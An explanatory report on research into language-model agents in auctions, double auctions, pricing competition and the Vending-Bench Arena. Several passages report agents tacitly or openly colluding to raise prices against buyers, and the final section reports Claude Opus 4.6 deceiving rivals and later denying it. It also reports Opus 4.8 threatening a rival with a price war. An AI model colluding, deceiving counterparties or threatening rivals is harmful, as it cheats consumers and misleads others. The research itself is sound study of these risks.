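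Suppose two agents are bidding on the same used guitar for their users, who value it at $30 and $24. Each agent submits one sealed bid, and the higher bid wins.

In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays the loser's bid. Suppose the guitar is worth $30 to one agent's user and $24 to the other's. If both agents bid those values, the first wins, pays $24 and gains $6. No other bid would have earned it more. A bid above $30 changes the result only if the rival's bid falls between $30 and that bid, and the agent then wins at a loss. A bid below $30 changes the result only if the rival's bid falls between that bid and $30, and the agent then misses a purchase worth making. This is always true, so the agent doesn't need to predict what the rival will bid. Economists call such a rule *strategy-proof*. Even a much more capable rival can win the guitar only by bidding more than $30, and it would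 then pay $30 for something worth $24 to its user.

In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that bids its full value gains nothing, so both agents bid less than the guitar is worth to them, by an amount that depends on what each expects the other to bid. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the textbook strategy for two bidders is to bid half their value, which here means $15 and $12. The first agent wins and gains $15. If it could predict the $12 bid, it would bid $13 and gain $17, with the extra $2 coming from the seller. If instead the second agent could predict the $15 bid, it would bid $16 and gain $8. The guitar would then go to the user who values it less, which loses $6 of value.

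The second-price rule doesn't protect agents from their own mistakes. An agent that bids too low misses purchases it should have made, and whoever wins instead pays less than they would have. The rule also needs an auctioneer the bidders trust, because a seller who can see the sealed bids could add a fake one just below the highest to raise the price.

### Language models as bidders

In an early experiment, *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) entered unequal models in the same auction. Three bidders competed openly for ten items, one at a time, and the price of each item rose until only one bidder was left. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo were always two of the bidders, and the researchers varied the third. Each item was worth twice its starting price, but the bidders received estimates that were 10% too high, so a careless winner could lose money.

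GPT-4 got the best TrueSkill rating of any language model. But a simple program, which always raised the price by the minimum and limited how often it bid on each item, beat most of the models in most settings. GPT-3.5-Turbo often dropped out with money left to spend. TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming, estimates skill from who beats whom, so it doesn't show how many dollars the better bidder gained.

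Most later work on auctions does not have different models bid against each other. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (first titled *Learning from Synthetic Labs*), Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three copies of one model compete for items worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder. The table shows how far the average bid was from the theoretically correct one, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The researchers estimated the human figures from published experiments.

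| Bidder | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Suppose a bidder values the item at $30 and faces two rivals who bid correctly. By a rough calculation, the correct bid earns $3.75 on average under either rule. In the first-price auction the correct bid is $20, and bidding $25 instead, an error about as large as GPT-4o's, cuts the average profit by 22%. In the second-price auction, bidding $27 instead of the correct $30 cuts it by only 3%. So the second-price rule would nearly erase the difference in profit between GPT-4o and a perfect bidder.

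Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, did even worse under the second-price rule than under the first-price one. Honest bidding is the best strategy under the second-price rule, but Llama-3-8B didn't bid honestly. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, was nearly perfect under both rules. A more capable model could hardly do better against other perfect bidders. None of these auctions mixed models, so they measure each model's errors, not how much one model would win from another.

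How an auctioneer presents the rule also affects the errors bidders make. In an *ascending clock* auction, the price rises in small steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, so the result is the same as in a second-price auction if everyone plays well. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the two formats using four older models.

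| Model | Average bid below true value, sealed | Average bid below true value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |

The gap between the best and worst model shrank from $4.80 to $1.10. The models' written plans help explain the sealed-bid errors. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids.

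Some changes in wording also reduced bidding errors, though less than the clock did. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error in the sealed auction from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about what their opponents would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Extra strategic thinking can hurt when the best strategy is to ignore opponents. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so these changes mostly help weaker models catch up.

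### When winners pay their own bids

Bidders who predict well do better under the first-price rule, but a platform can do much of the predicting for everyone. Some advertising platforms show each bidder the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid. The bidder then only has to multiply each chance by the profit from winning at that bid. If an item is worth $30, a bid of $15 with a 50% chance earns $7.50 on average, and a bid of $20 with a 70% chance earns $7.

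Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, gave this task to six small open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using win estimates built from eBay prices. When the researchers cut off the reasoning after 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), the models' mistakes lost them 7% to 17% of what a calculator's bids would have earned. The wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu, and several models often chose it after writing down figures that supported a different bid.

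Five of the models also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's lead over a model that did no reasoning, for about a cent per decision. Given good estimates, even small models capture nearly all the available gain, so a flagship model would add little.

Skill matters far more when bidders have to learn the odds for themselves. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Bazaar, a market built at Visa Research in which one language model and three simple programs sold products to 24 customers over about 79 rounds. Each round, every merchant sent each customer a sealed offer with a product design and a price, and the customer took the offer that suited it best. Losing merchants saw only the winning offers and had to work out from them what each customer wanted. Midway through, half of the customers changed their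 tastes without warning.

Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort made $2,976, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning made $266. GPT-5.4 at high effort made $1,936, so most of that 11-fold gap came from reasoning rather than the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of its auctions and Opus won 68%, but Opus earned more because it charged more per sale.

Thompson sampling, a learning method from 1933, made $1,426 and beat nine of the 21 model set-ups. Even Opus made less than a third of what a merchant with perfect hindsight could have made. Unlike the auctions with published odds, this simulation leaves a lot of room for skill. However, the rival merchants were simple programs and each model played in a separate market, so the leader did not take its extra $2,710 from GPT-5.4.

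### Call markets, double auctions and posted offers

A market with many buyers and many sellers also needs a rule for deciding who trades with whom. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) ran the same small economy under five different rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade one unit per period. The best possible result is three trades with a total surplus of 120. Three buyers and three sellers are willing to trade at any price between 65 and 70, so competition should push prices into that range.

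Three of the rules are common in real markets:

- In a *call market*, everyone submits a sealed bid or asking price. Software then matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices for as long as the bid covers the asking price. Stock exchanges often set their opening and closing prices this way.
- In a *continuous double auction*, buyers and sellers post offers openly and anyone can accept a standing offer at any time. Most stock trading during the day works like this. Chupilkin's version gave each agent one turn per period.
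- In a *posted-offer market*, sellers set take-it-or-leave-it prices and buyers choose among them, as in a shop.

The other two rules were posted bids, where buyers set the prices, and bargaining in random pairs, where each side made one proposal. The table shows how efficient each model's markets were.

| Rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
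| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Random pairs | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

Three of the four models exceeded 90% in the call market, and all four did worse with posted offers. The call market is easy for agents because each one only has to name a sensible price, and the software works out the trades. In the posted-offer market, buyers chose at the same moment and each seller had one unit, so if all four buyers picked the cheapest seller, three of them bought nothing. To avoid this, buyers have to guess what the others will do, and one clever buyer can't solve the problem for everybody. The posted-offer markets averaged only 1.5 trades per period.

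No model was best under every rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash was perfect in the call market and worst by far in the double auction. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all five rules, but its lead ranged from 3 points in random pairs to 18 points with posted bids. A firm that chooses a model based on results from one kind of market could easily choose badly for another.

The rules also changed which side got the money. Buyers kept 84% of the surplus with posted offers and 14% with posted bids, so the side that set the prices got the smaller share both times. But in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, sellers named the first price and kept 63%. Those sellers could start high and come down, whereas a seller with one take-it-or-leave-it price can't, and the models seem to have set cautious prices to be sure of a sale.

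Each market in this experiment ran on a single model, so the results do not show whether GPT-5 would take money from GPT-5 mini in a mixed market.

### Random traders and patient ones

Some of the best evidence on how little skill a market needs comes from *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a double auction with programs that named random prices. The programs had no memory or strategy, and their only restriction was that a buyer could not bid more than its value and a seller could not ask for less than its cost. The programs realised about 99% of the possible surplus, roughly what people achieved in the same markets. Without the restriction, efficiency fell sharply.

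Even when buyers bid at random, goods tend to go to those who value them most, mainly because the budget limit stops buyers from bidding more than a good is worth to them. Suppose the lowest asking price is $60. A buyer who values the good at $100 and names a random price between zero and $100 will bid enough 40% of the time, while a buyer who values it at $50 never will because the limit caps their bid at $50.

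Language models have done worse. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded for five rounds. Competition should lead to six trades per round at about $2. The researchers ran each market ten times, again with one model playing every trader.

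| Traders | Trades per round | Average efficiency | Spread of prices around $2, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 5.6 | not reported | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | 87% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 70% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 53% | 15.6% |

The smallest model did best. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents mostly improved on the standing offer by one cent at a time and waited to trade until the gap between bids and asking prices had almost closed. If the best bid is $1.50 and the lowest asking price is $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns, and a round lasted at most 300. Many agents ran out of time while a profitable trade was still available. More turns might have helped, but slow trading would still be worse for traders.

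The comparison with random traders is rough, because the two experiments used different values and time limits. Chupilkin's double auction also captured only 71.5% of the surplus, but his agents had one turn per period and the random programs had many. Even so, when random prices capture 99% of the surplus, intelligent agents can add almost nothing to it. They can change who gets it, and they can shrink it if they all hold out for better prices at once.

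Holding out may still benefit a single agent. Gemini's agents accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so a GPT-5.4 seller in a market full of Gemini buyers would probably get close to its asking price. This is a guess, because Struski and colleagues did not mix models, but GPT-5.2 gained from similar patience against GPT-5-mini in Liang and Xu's supplier contracts. Such an advantage would explain how a model that makes a poor market on its own could still come out ahead in a mixed one. A patient seller could also take advantage of random traders, even though their market is efficient, by waiting for a buyer who happens to name a high price.

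One side of a market can also gain a growing lead because of its role, even when all the agents are equally capable. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes a simulated electricity market in which every buyer and seller ran on a language model. The sellers' share of the surplus grew from round to round because buyers preferred a shrinking gain to no trade. When simple learning programs replaced the language models, the sellers' gains levelled off after about 40 rounds and the buyers' stayed roughly constant.

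### The first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found an advantage that has little to do with bargaining or price. They simulated a market in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each assistant searched for businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one.

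All the models strongly favored the first proposal to arrive and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results mattered much less, and the frontier models mostly ignored it.

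Taking the first proposal does the customer no harm if the proposals are equally good, but it does when a better one is on its way. The researchers suspect this partly explains why customers' total gains fell when the assistants were given 100 search results instead of three. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

In this market, a flagship model that spends a minute working out the perfect offer may lose to a small model that sends a mediocre one in two seconds. Sharp and colleagues list speed as a quality separate from intelligence, and here it would be worth more. The marketplace could stop rewarding speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them together, much as a call market does. Businesses would then have to compete on price and quality, provided that the assistants actually compare the proposals they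 receive.

The main score in this study was consumer welfare, the value customers received minus what they paid. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so a low score can mean either that a customer got the wrong meal, which wastes value, or that they paid a high price for the right one, which shifts value to the business. The score also does not measure how much a business with a stronger model would take from a rival with a weaker one.

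## Sellers setting prices against one another

Pricing experiments can measure how much one business takes from another. Two or more sellers offer similar products to the same customers and set their prices at the same time. They then see everyone's prices and their own sales before setting prices again, often for hundreds of rounds. Economists call this repeated *Bertrand competition*, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

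### The temptation to undercut

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built a market with four sellers. If we treat its units as dollars, each product costs $1 to make. Customers like low prices but differ in which product they like best, so a seller that charges a little more than its rivals loses only some of its customers. Customers who find every price too high buy nothing.

At the *competitive price*, or *Nash price*, no seller could earn more by changing its price while the others kept theirs. In Lee's market this price is $1.33, and each seller earns $0.08 per potential customer in each round. The *joint-monopoly price*, which a single owner of all four firms would charge, is $2.05, and each seller earns $0.20.

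The four sellers would all be better off at $2.05, but each has a reason to charge less. Suppose one seller drops its price to $1.50 while its three rivals stay at $2.05. Its margin falls from $1.05 to $0.50, but its share of customers rises from 19% to 68%. It earns $0.34, and each rival's profit falls to $0.08, about what a seller would earn under full competition.

The price cut pays off only if the rivals are slow to respond. If they drop to $1.33 for good, the seller that cut its price gains $0.14 in one round and then loses $0.12 in every later round, compared with staying at $2.05, so it is worse off after two rounds of punishment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how patient a seller must be to resist cutting its price. It divides the one-off gain from the cut ($0.14) by the difference between the profit in that round and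 the competitive profit ($0.26). The result here is 54%, so a seller that expects this punishment should hold its price if a dollar next round is worth more than 54 cents to it now.

Rivals engage in *tacit collusion* when they hold prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Lee measures it with a *collusion index*, which earlier researchers developed for simpler pricing programs. The index is the average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the monopoly profit minus the competitive profit. Competitive profits score 0 and monopoly profits score 1, so an average profit of $0.14 scores about 0.5. The index can mislead when sellers charge far more than $2.05, because customers stop buying and profits fall as low as they would in a price war.

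### Agents that avoid price wars

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) introduced this way of testing language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put a GPT-4 agent in charge of each of the two firms in a market that other economists had used to test simpler learning programs. They told the agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents saw the last 100 rounds and wrote notes to themselves, because the model has no memory between rounds. The agents could not message each other, but prices still rose quickly above the competitive level.

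One version of the instructions included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, while another repeatedly emphasized protecting profitability. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but profits came close to the monopoly level with the second. Agents given the second version also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and let the market continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

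In another market, the two firms had different instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the reminder about undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more. GPT-4 ran both firms, so the difference in earnings came from a few words in the prompt.

The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the two-seller test in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort. Each seller earned 27 cents per potential customer on average, compared with 22 cents under full competition and 34 cents under a monopoly.

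### Four makers' models in one market

Lee's study puts models from different companies in the same market. It uses the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee set each model's reasoning as low as its company allows and tested 11 mixes of the models in a market of four firms. In four mixes one model ran all four firms, in six mixes two models ran two firms each, and in the last mix each model ran one firm. Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured results over the last 50 rounds.

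The four models are roughly similar in strength, so the study isolates the effect of disposition from that of capability. The match is imperfect, since GPT-5 nano costs a twentieth as much as Claude Haiku per input token, and some of its poor results may be due to lower capability.

The table shows the markets where all four sellers used the same model.

| Model | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled on stable prices |
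|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT sellers had the highest prices and the lowest profits. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted so far above $2.05 that most customers stopped buying. The Gemini sellers all opened at $3.00, and in four runs they stayed there and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

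### The seller that raises the price earns least

The next table shows the average profit of each model's sellers in the six markets that two models shared. Profits are in cents per potential customer, converted from Lee's index. Under full competition each seller would earn about 8 cents, and under a monopoly about 20.

| Models in the market | Higher earner | Lower earner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Claude, 19.5 | Gemini, 18.7 |
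| DeepSeek and Gemini | DeepSeek, 18.6 | Gemini, 15.2 |
| DeepSeek and Claude | DeepSeek, 12.8 | Claude, 11.4 |
| Gemini and GPT | Gemini, 14.4 | GPT, 10.2 |
| Claude and GPT | Claude, 11.1 | GPT, 4.3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | DeepSeek, 11.3 | GPT, 2.4 |

Every pairing is consistent with the ranking DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini, GPT, from first to last. In the market where all four models competed, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek, with Gemini third and GPT again last.

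Among the three models that can sustain high prices, Gemini does the most to raise them and earns the least. It opens at $3.00, while Claude usually opens at $2.50. Prices then fall for about 30 rounds and mostly level off, and they tend to level off higher in markets with Gemini. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini ended at $1.85 and DeepSeek at $1.79. The lower price won DeepSeek enough extra customers to earn 22% more. The gap lasted because, after round 30, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it.

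Economists call this pattern *price leadership*. The leader keeps the price up, and the followers charge slightly less and sell more. Something similar happens when sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), the four largest firms held back production, which pushed prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, produced more than its competitive amount and earned over twice its competitive profit. GPT-4 ran every firm, so the smallest firm's advantage came from its position in the market.

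A seller's profit can depend more on which rivals it faces than on how much it outearns them. In a market of four DeepSeek sellers, each earned about 11 cents. When Gemini replaced two of them, the remaining DeepSeek sellers earned 18.6 cents each, a gain more than twice as large as their lead over Gemini. When GPT replaced two instead, the remaining DeepSeek sellers earned almost the same as in the all-DeepSeek market, although they outearned GPT by a much wider margin than they did Gemini. Ranking the markets by DeepSeek's profit share would therefore put the GPT market first, even though DeepSeek sellers earned more in the Gemini market.

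### The same model with different set-ups

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests a harsher market, in which the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller, with ties split equally. Each unit costs 10 cents to make, and customers will pay up to 36 cents. Competition between two sellers should push the price down to between 10 and 12.6 cents.

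Most of the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers varied how they used it. Each set-up has a three-part label:

- P means that the model names one price. D means that it gives a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and software draws a price from this distribution.
- R means that the model sees the raw record of past rounds. S means that it sees a summary.
- The number is how many rounds pass between the model's decisions.

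A P-R-1 agent reads the raw record and names a price every round, much like the agents Fish and colleagues used. A D-S-25 agent reads a summary and updates its probabilities every 25 rounds. Whether an agent can see its rivals' prices is a separate choice.

When both sellers used the same model, the split of the surplus between sellers and customers depended largely on which model it was. Two P-R-1 agents kept prices high and left customers only 15% of the surplus. Two D-S-25 agents drove prices close to cost and left customers 95%, as did two D-S-50 agents.

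Bichler and colleagues also matched D-S-25 against four simpler pricing programs that learn from their own results. D-S-25 took 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting the other programs while they were still trying out higher prices. The low prices left customers with 72% to 84% of the surplus. D-S-25's share of profit was 72% to 74% in the last tenth of the rounds, so its lead hardly grew. The lead might well shrink in a longer contest, since markets of such programs take between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle.

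Programs that learn faster can beat a language model. One, called coin betting, uses the rival's price to work out what every possible price would have earned. It stayed just below P-R-1's high price and took 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. Against another program, P-R-1 took 46% of the combined profit over 100 rounds, and about 35% in the last 40.

### What hiding rivals' prices changes

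When Bichler and colleagues hid rival prices from two P-R-1 agents in a market like Lee's, the rise above the competitive price shrank by about half. Replacing the raw record with a summary had a similar effect.

The effect was less predictable when the two sellers had different set-ups. The table shows four runs in the harsher market, measured over the last 100 rounds. In the hidden cases, only P-R-1 could see its rival's price.

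| Sellers | Rival prices | Average market price | Leading seller and its share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-R-1 and D-S-1 | Visible to both | 36 cents | D-S-1, 66% |
| P-R-1 and D-S-1 | Hidden from D-S-1 | 26 cents | D-S-1, 71% |
| P-R-1 and P-S-1 | Visible to both | 28 cents | P-S-1, 86% |
| P-R-1 and P-S-1 | Hidden from P-S-1 | 25 cents | P-R-1, 75% |

In the first run, P-R-1 stayed at the 36-cent maximum. D-S-1 matched that price in two of every three rounds and won every customer in the rest by charging just over a cent less. When D-S-1 couldn't see P-R-1's price, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked and followed P-R-1 up and down. Hiding prices lowered what customers paid, but the price stayed far above cost, and the seller with less information still earned more. In the other pairing, hiding prices changed which seller won. Each row is a single run, so the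 exact shares could easily change in a repeat run.

### Rivals of unequal strength

Keppo and colleagues directly tested the effect of model size, using versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters as sellers in the same kind of market that Fish and colleagues used. Two of the larger models settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. A larger model paired with a smaller one settled at $1.78, 21% above it. The mixed pair still colluded, but took 458 rounds to settle on a price instead of 195.

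In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model's price ended near $1.75 and the smaller model's near $1.80. Under the market's demand formula, those prices yield a profit of about 34 cents per potential customer for the larger model and 30 cents for the smaller, so the larger model gets 53% of the total. Each would earn 22 cents under full competition, so even the smaller model earns about a third more than it would there. The larger model's 4-cent lead over its rival is much smaller than the 12 cents it gains from high prices.

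An advantage in information can even lower the profit of the seller that has it. In another test, both sellers ran on the larger model, but only one could see its rival's past prices. That seller settled at $1.55 and the other at $1.60. By the same formula, the better-informed seller earns about 12% more than its rival, but about 15% less than it would if both could see past prices and settled at $1.80.

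Keppo and colleagues then tried GPT-5-mini, which they consider more capable. Two GPT-5-mini sellers settled at $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. At that price each earns 24 cents, less than the 33 cents that two of the DeepSeek models earn at $1.80. When the researchers told both GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, at which each would earn about 2 cents, so a shopkeeper would be unlikely to give that instruction voluntarily.

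There is less evidence on reasoning effort. Bichler and colleagues repeated the visible-price market with P-R-1 and P-S-1 using GPT-5.6 Terra. With reasoning off, both sellers charged the maximum in almost every round and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price stayed high at 34 cents, but P-R-1 took 96% of the profit. Each setting was run only once, and both sellers had the same reasoning setting. Extra reasoning helped in Ahmed and colleagues' Bazaar market, but the rivals there were simple programs. A more useful test would have one language-model seller reason harder than another.

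### What buyers lose

Anthropic has found that its agents collude on prices whether or not they can communicate directly. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing experiments in which three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Rival shops in the Vending-Bench Arena simulation have also tried this kind of open price-fixing. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny.

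Anthropic attributes such behavior to similarity, because agents with the same model and the same information tend to make the same choice. Lee's results only partly support the idea that a variety of models would make a market safer for buyers. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a gap that could easily be chance, though the market with all four models came close to competition, with an index of 0.02. Mixing in a different kind of program may protect buyers better. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a simple trial-and-error learner, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

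Adding sellers also brings prices closer to the competitive level, but probably by less than Keppo and colleagues report. They find prices 11% above that level with four sellers and 3% above it with five, but they measure both against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee calculates that the competitive price with four sellers in the same market is $1.33, so the four-seller price of $1.63 was about 23% above it. In Bichler and colleagues' market, four P-R-1 agents all charged the maximum price from round 74 onwards.

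When Lee's four sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, buyers lose 66 cents per potential customer in each round, and the sellers together gain 48 cents. The other 18 cents is lost to both sides because 24% of customers now buy nothing, compared with 2% before. In the market that DeepSeek and Gemini shared, buyers lost 45 cents per round compared with full competition. The two DeepSeek sellers together earned only 7 cents more than the two Gemini sellers, so the gap between the sellers' earnings was much smaller than the buyers' loss.

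Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and most of these agents never made one. Lee adds that a regulator who looks for the firm that raised the price will find the one that gained least from the increase. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring pricing agents' reasoning cannot detect collusion between them. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system against different rivals, including the information it receives and how often it updates. They also suggest that platforms could show sellers delayed or summarised prices. Their own runs suggest that this would help only sometimes, because D-S-1 kept charging far more than cost even when it could not see its rival's price.

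## Vending-Bench Arena: rival shops at one location

The sellers in the pricing experiments had a fixed cost and never ran out of goods, so price was their only decision. In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs a vending machine business at the same location as its rivals. It has to find wholesalers, bargain with them, keep its machine stocked, set prices and answer complaints. An agent can get ahead by managing its business well or by profiting at the expense of suppliers, customers or rivals.

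The Arena grew out of a single-shop test that Petersson described in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs of that test, but every model had runs that failed. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and it rarely recovered.

### How the game works

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' current single-shop version, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email and moves the deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on its prices, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

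Some suppliers in the simulation quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to a deal, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, and the agent is told that nothing else counts.

The Arena adds competing agents, each with its own machine at the same location. They can email, undercut or trade goods with one another, but each is still scored on its own balance. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the agents know their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are, because each one uses a human name. An agent can also report a rival to the management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every report gets the same automatic reply and that nobody intervenes.

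Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option. The Arena is therefore closer to Bichler and colleagues' market of identical products than to Lee's market, where a slightly more expensive seller kept most of its customers.

### The rounds of 2026

The Arena drew wide attention in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 played it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus organised a price cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later in the simulation, and sold KitKats and Snickers at a steep markup to rivals desperate for stock.

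A later round set GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 made more money, even though Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 when it runs a shop alone and GPT-5.5 averages $7,524. Opus 4.8 then lost to both, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 over five games, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

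The next two rounds have published balances for all three players. In July, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the Japanese site TechFeed gives their approximate Arena balances. The September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column shows each model's average without rivals.

| Round | Model | Average balance in the Arena | Average balance alone |
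|---|---|---|---|
| July, six games | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| July, six games | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
| July, six games | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | outside the top ten |
| September, four games | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| September, four games | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| September, four games | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

Opus 5 made $11,182 operating alone. In the Arena, it made about $7,000 and came second. TechRepublic mistakenly presents the $11,182 as the result of a year of competition.

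In late September, GPT-6 Astra led the single-shop ranking with $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.7 followed.

All these rankings depend on few runs, usually five or six per model for the single shop and four to six games for an Arena round. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games in September, but if three equally good models played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's win is still believable because the model also beat the other two by a wide margin in the single-shop test. The $164 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is effectively a tie, and the gap of about $400 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 probably is too.

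### Competition narrowed the lead

GPT-6 Sol won in September, but its lead over its rivals was smaller in the Arena than in separate runs. In separate runs, it made 56% more than Opus 5.5 and 37% more than Grok 4.7. In the Arena, it made 30% more than Opus 5.5 and 33% more than Grok 4.7. If it had won by taking its rivals' business, its lead should have been bigger in the Arena.

All three models also earned less when they competed. Their single-shop averages add up to $34,200 and their Arena balances to $26,554, a drop of 22%. Part of the difference probably went to customers through lower prices. The comparison is rough because the two tests may differ in customers per machine.

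The lead may be smaller partly because a rival can copy a price within a day. A good supplier contract, which an agent negotiates by private email, is much harder to copy, so a lasting advantage is more likely to come from low costs.

Money and stock carry over from day to day in the Arena, so being ahead could in principle help an agent get further ahead. The vending machine limits this, because once an agent can afford to keep its machine full, extra money does not bring it more customers. Opus 5 planned for a second machine, seemingly because of this limit, although the rules gave it only one.

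A shop could also use its cash to fund a price war. Opus 4.8 warned a rival that it had far larger cash reserves and that the rival "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". The threat makes sense, but the reserves did not help Opus 4.8 much, since it lost its Arena round.

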